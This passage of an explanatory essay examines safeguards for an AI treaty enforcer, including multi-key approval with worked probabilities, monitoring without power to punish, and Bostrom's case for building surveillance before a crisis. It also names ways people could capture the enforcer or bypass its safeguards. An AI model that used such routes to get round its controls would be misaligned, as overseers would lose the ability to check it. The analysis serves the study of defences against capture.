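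Withholding information is a weaker safeguard if the information still exists. EFF explains that under American defence regulations, the government has "collected" information only once an employee has received it for use, so the NSA could store the communications of millions of people indefinitely without having collected any of them. A treaty that restricted only what people may look at would have the same weakness, because a usurper could change the rule and read the whole archive. Equipment that never gathers the information is a better protection. For example, putting the NSA's taps on the coast would have limited it more reliably than a rule about how it used its taps inland.

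Requiring several parties' permission makes the enforcer harder to steal but can also make it harder to use. Suppose five institutions hold keys, a usurper has a 10 per cent chance of obtaining each key, and each institution has a 95 per cent chance of approving a proper request in time. If all these events are independent, the results are as follows.

| Keys required | Usurper can operate the enforcer | Proper request succeeds |
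|---|---|---|
| One particular key | 10% | 95% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 99.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 77% |

Requiring any three of the five keys looks best because it improves both security and reliability, but the chances of each key being compromised are rarely independent. An invader who occupied a country would get every key held there, so the institutions holding the keys would need to be in different countries, preferably rival ones. A flaw in software that all five used could give a hacker every key at once. The engineers who maintain the enforcer might also be able to bypass the keys.

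The people entitled to run the enforcer also pose a problem. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority who want more power might remove safeguards when they become inconvenient. It concludes that the problem is not clearly impossible to solve, but that it is unclear how easy solving it would be. A safeguard is most useful if removing it takes long enough for other parties to notice and leaves them able to stop the enforcer.

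The parties could also let the AI monitor without giving it any power to punish. This would remove most of the danger of capture under the carbon, fisheries and missile treaties. But if an agreement requires detailed records about individuals, the records are dangerous even if the monitor cannot punish anyone, because whoever seizes them can use their own police. The occupiers did this with the Dutch register, which had no power to arrest anyone.

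These protections work least well when the enforcer is policing biological weapons, which is also when they matter most. Five institutions can take a week to approve a fine for excess emissions, but if someone might release a virus tonight, governments would want an enforcer that could act without waiting for the institutions' approval. That power would also make the enforcer most attractive to a usurper.

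### Building before the crisis

Bostrom responds to the worry about turnkey totalitarianism by arguing that refusing to build a surveillance system does not guarantee that nobody will. A careful project begun in a period of calm might pre-empt a worse one that frightened governments would rush to build in a crisis. He thinks a reliable system would take many years to set up, while a new danger could come with only hours or days of warning. A careful project could therefore reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism, despite carrying some risk itself. Even if it increased the risk, he adds, the protection might still be worth it.

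Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a crisis in which governments would build a system in haste, and a 50 per cent chance that such a system would lead to totalitarian rule. Without a careful project, the risk of totalitarian rule is then 10 per cent. A careful system with a 4 per cent risk would be safer, provided it fully replaced the hasty one.

Critics can answer that building the careful system might not be safer than building nothing, because leaders in a crisis could strip out its safeguards and save themselves years of work. If they did this in half of all crises, and the stripped system were as dangerous as a hasty one, the total risk would rise from 4 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the careful system's own risk were 6 per cent, the total would be about 11 per cent, which is higher than if the parties had built nothing.

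American experience offers some support to both sides. In 2003 Congress ended Total Information Awareness, a surveillance programme begun under President George W. Bush, because of privacy concerns and a public outcry. Yet Democracy Now! quotes Bamford's 2012 judgement that the NSA's secret programme in some measure realised it. Bostrom could argue that Congress's refusal only moved the work somewhere with less public control. A critic could argue that if a vote in Congress did not restrain the surveillance, a careful project's safeguards might not either.

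Critics also question whether a government would use the system for its stated purpose. If it could watch everyone, it might neglect the search for plotters and concentrate on its opponents, and Bostrom accepts that better social control could protect despots from rebellion. Vaccines and protective equipment might reduce the danger without giving anyone that power. Bostrom's case for universal surveillance, however, concerns inventions that would devastate civilisation by default, which excludes any that vaccines could handle in time. An invention of that kind may never appear.

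Pre-emption does not justify surveillance of individuals under a carbon or fisheries treaty, because a government would not need such surveillance even in a crisis. For missiles, the hasty project might be an enforcer that one superpower imposed on everyone else, and a monitor that rivals had built together in advance could give other countries an alternative to support. For biological weapons, the careful project could begin with the DNA suppliers and high-risk laboratories. These measures would not leave a camera in every home, though Bostrom warns that they cover only some of the dangers and might work only for a time.
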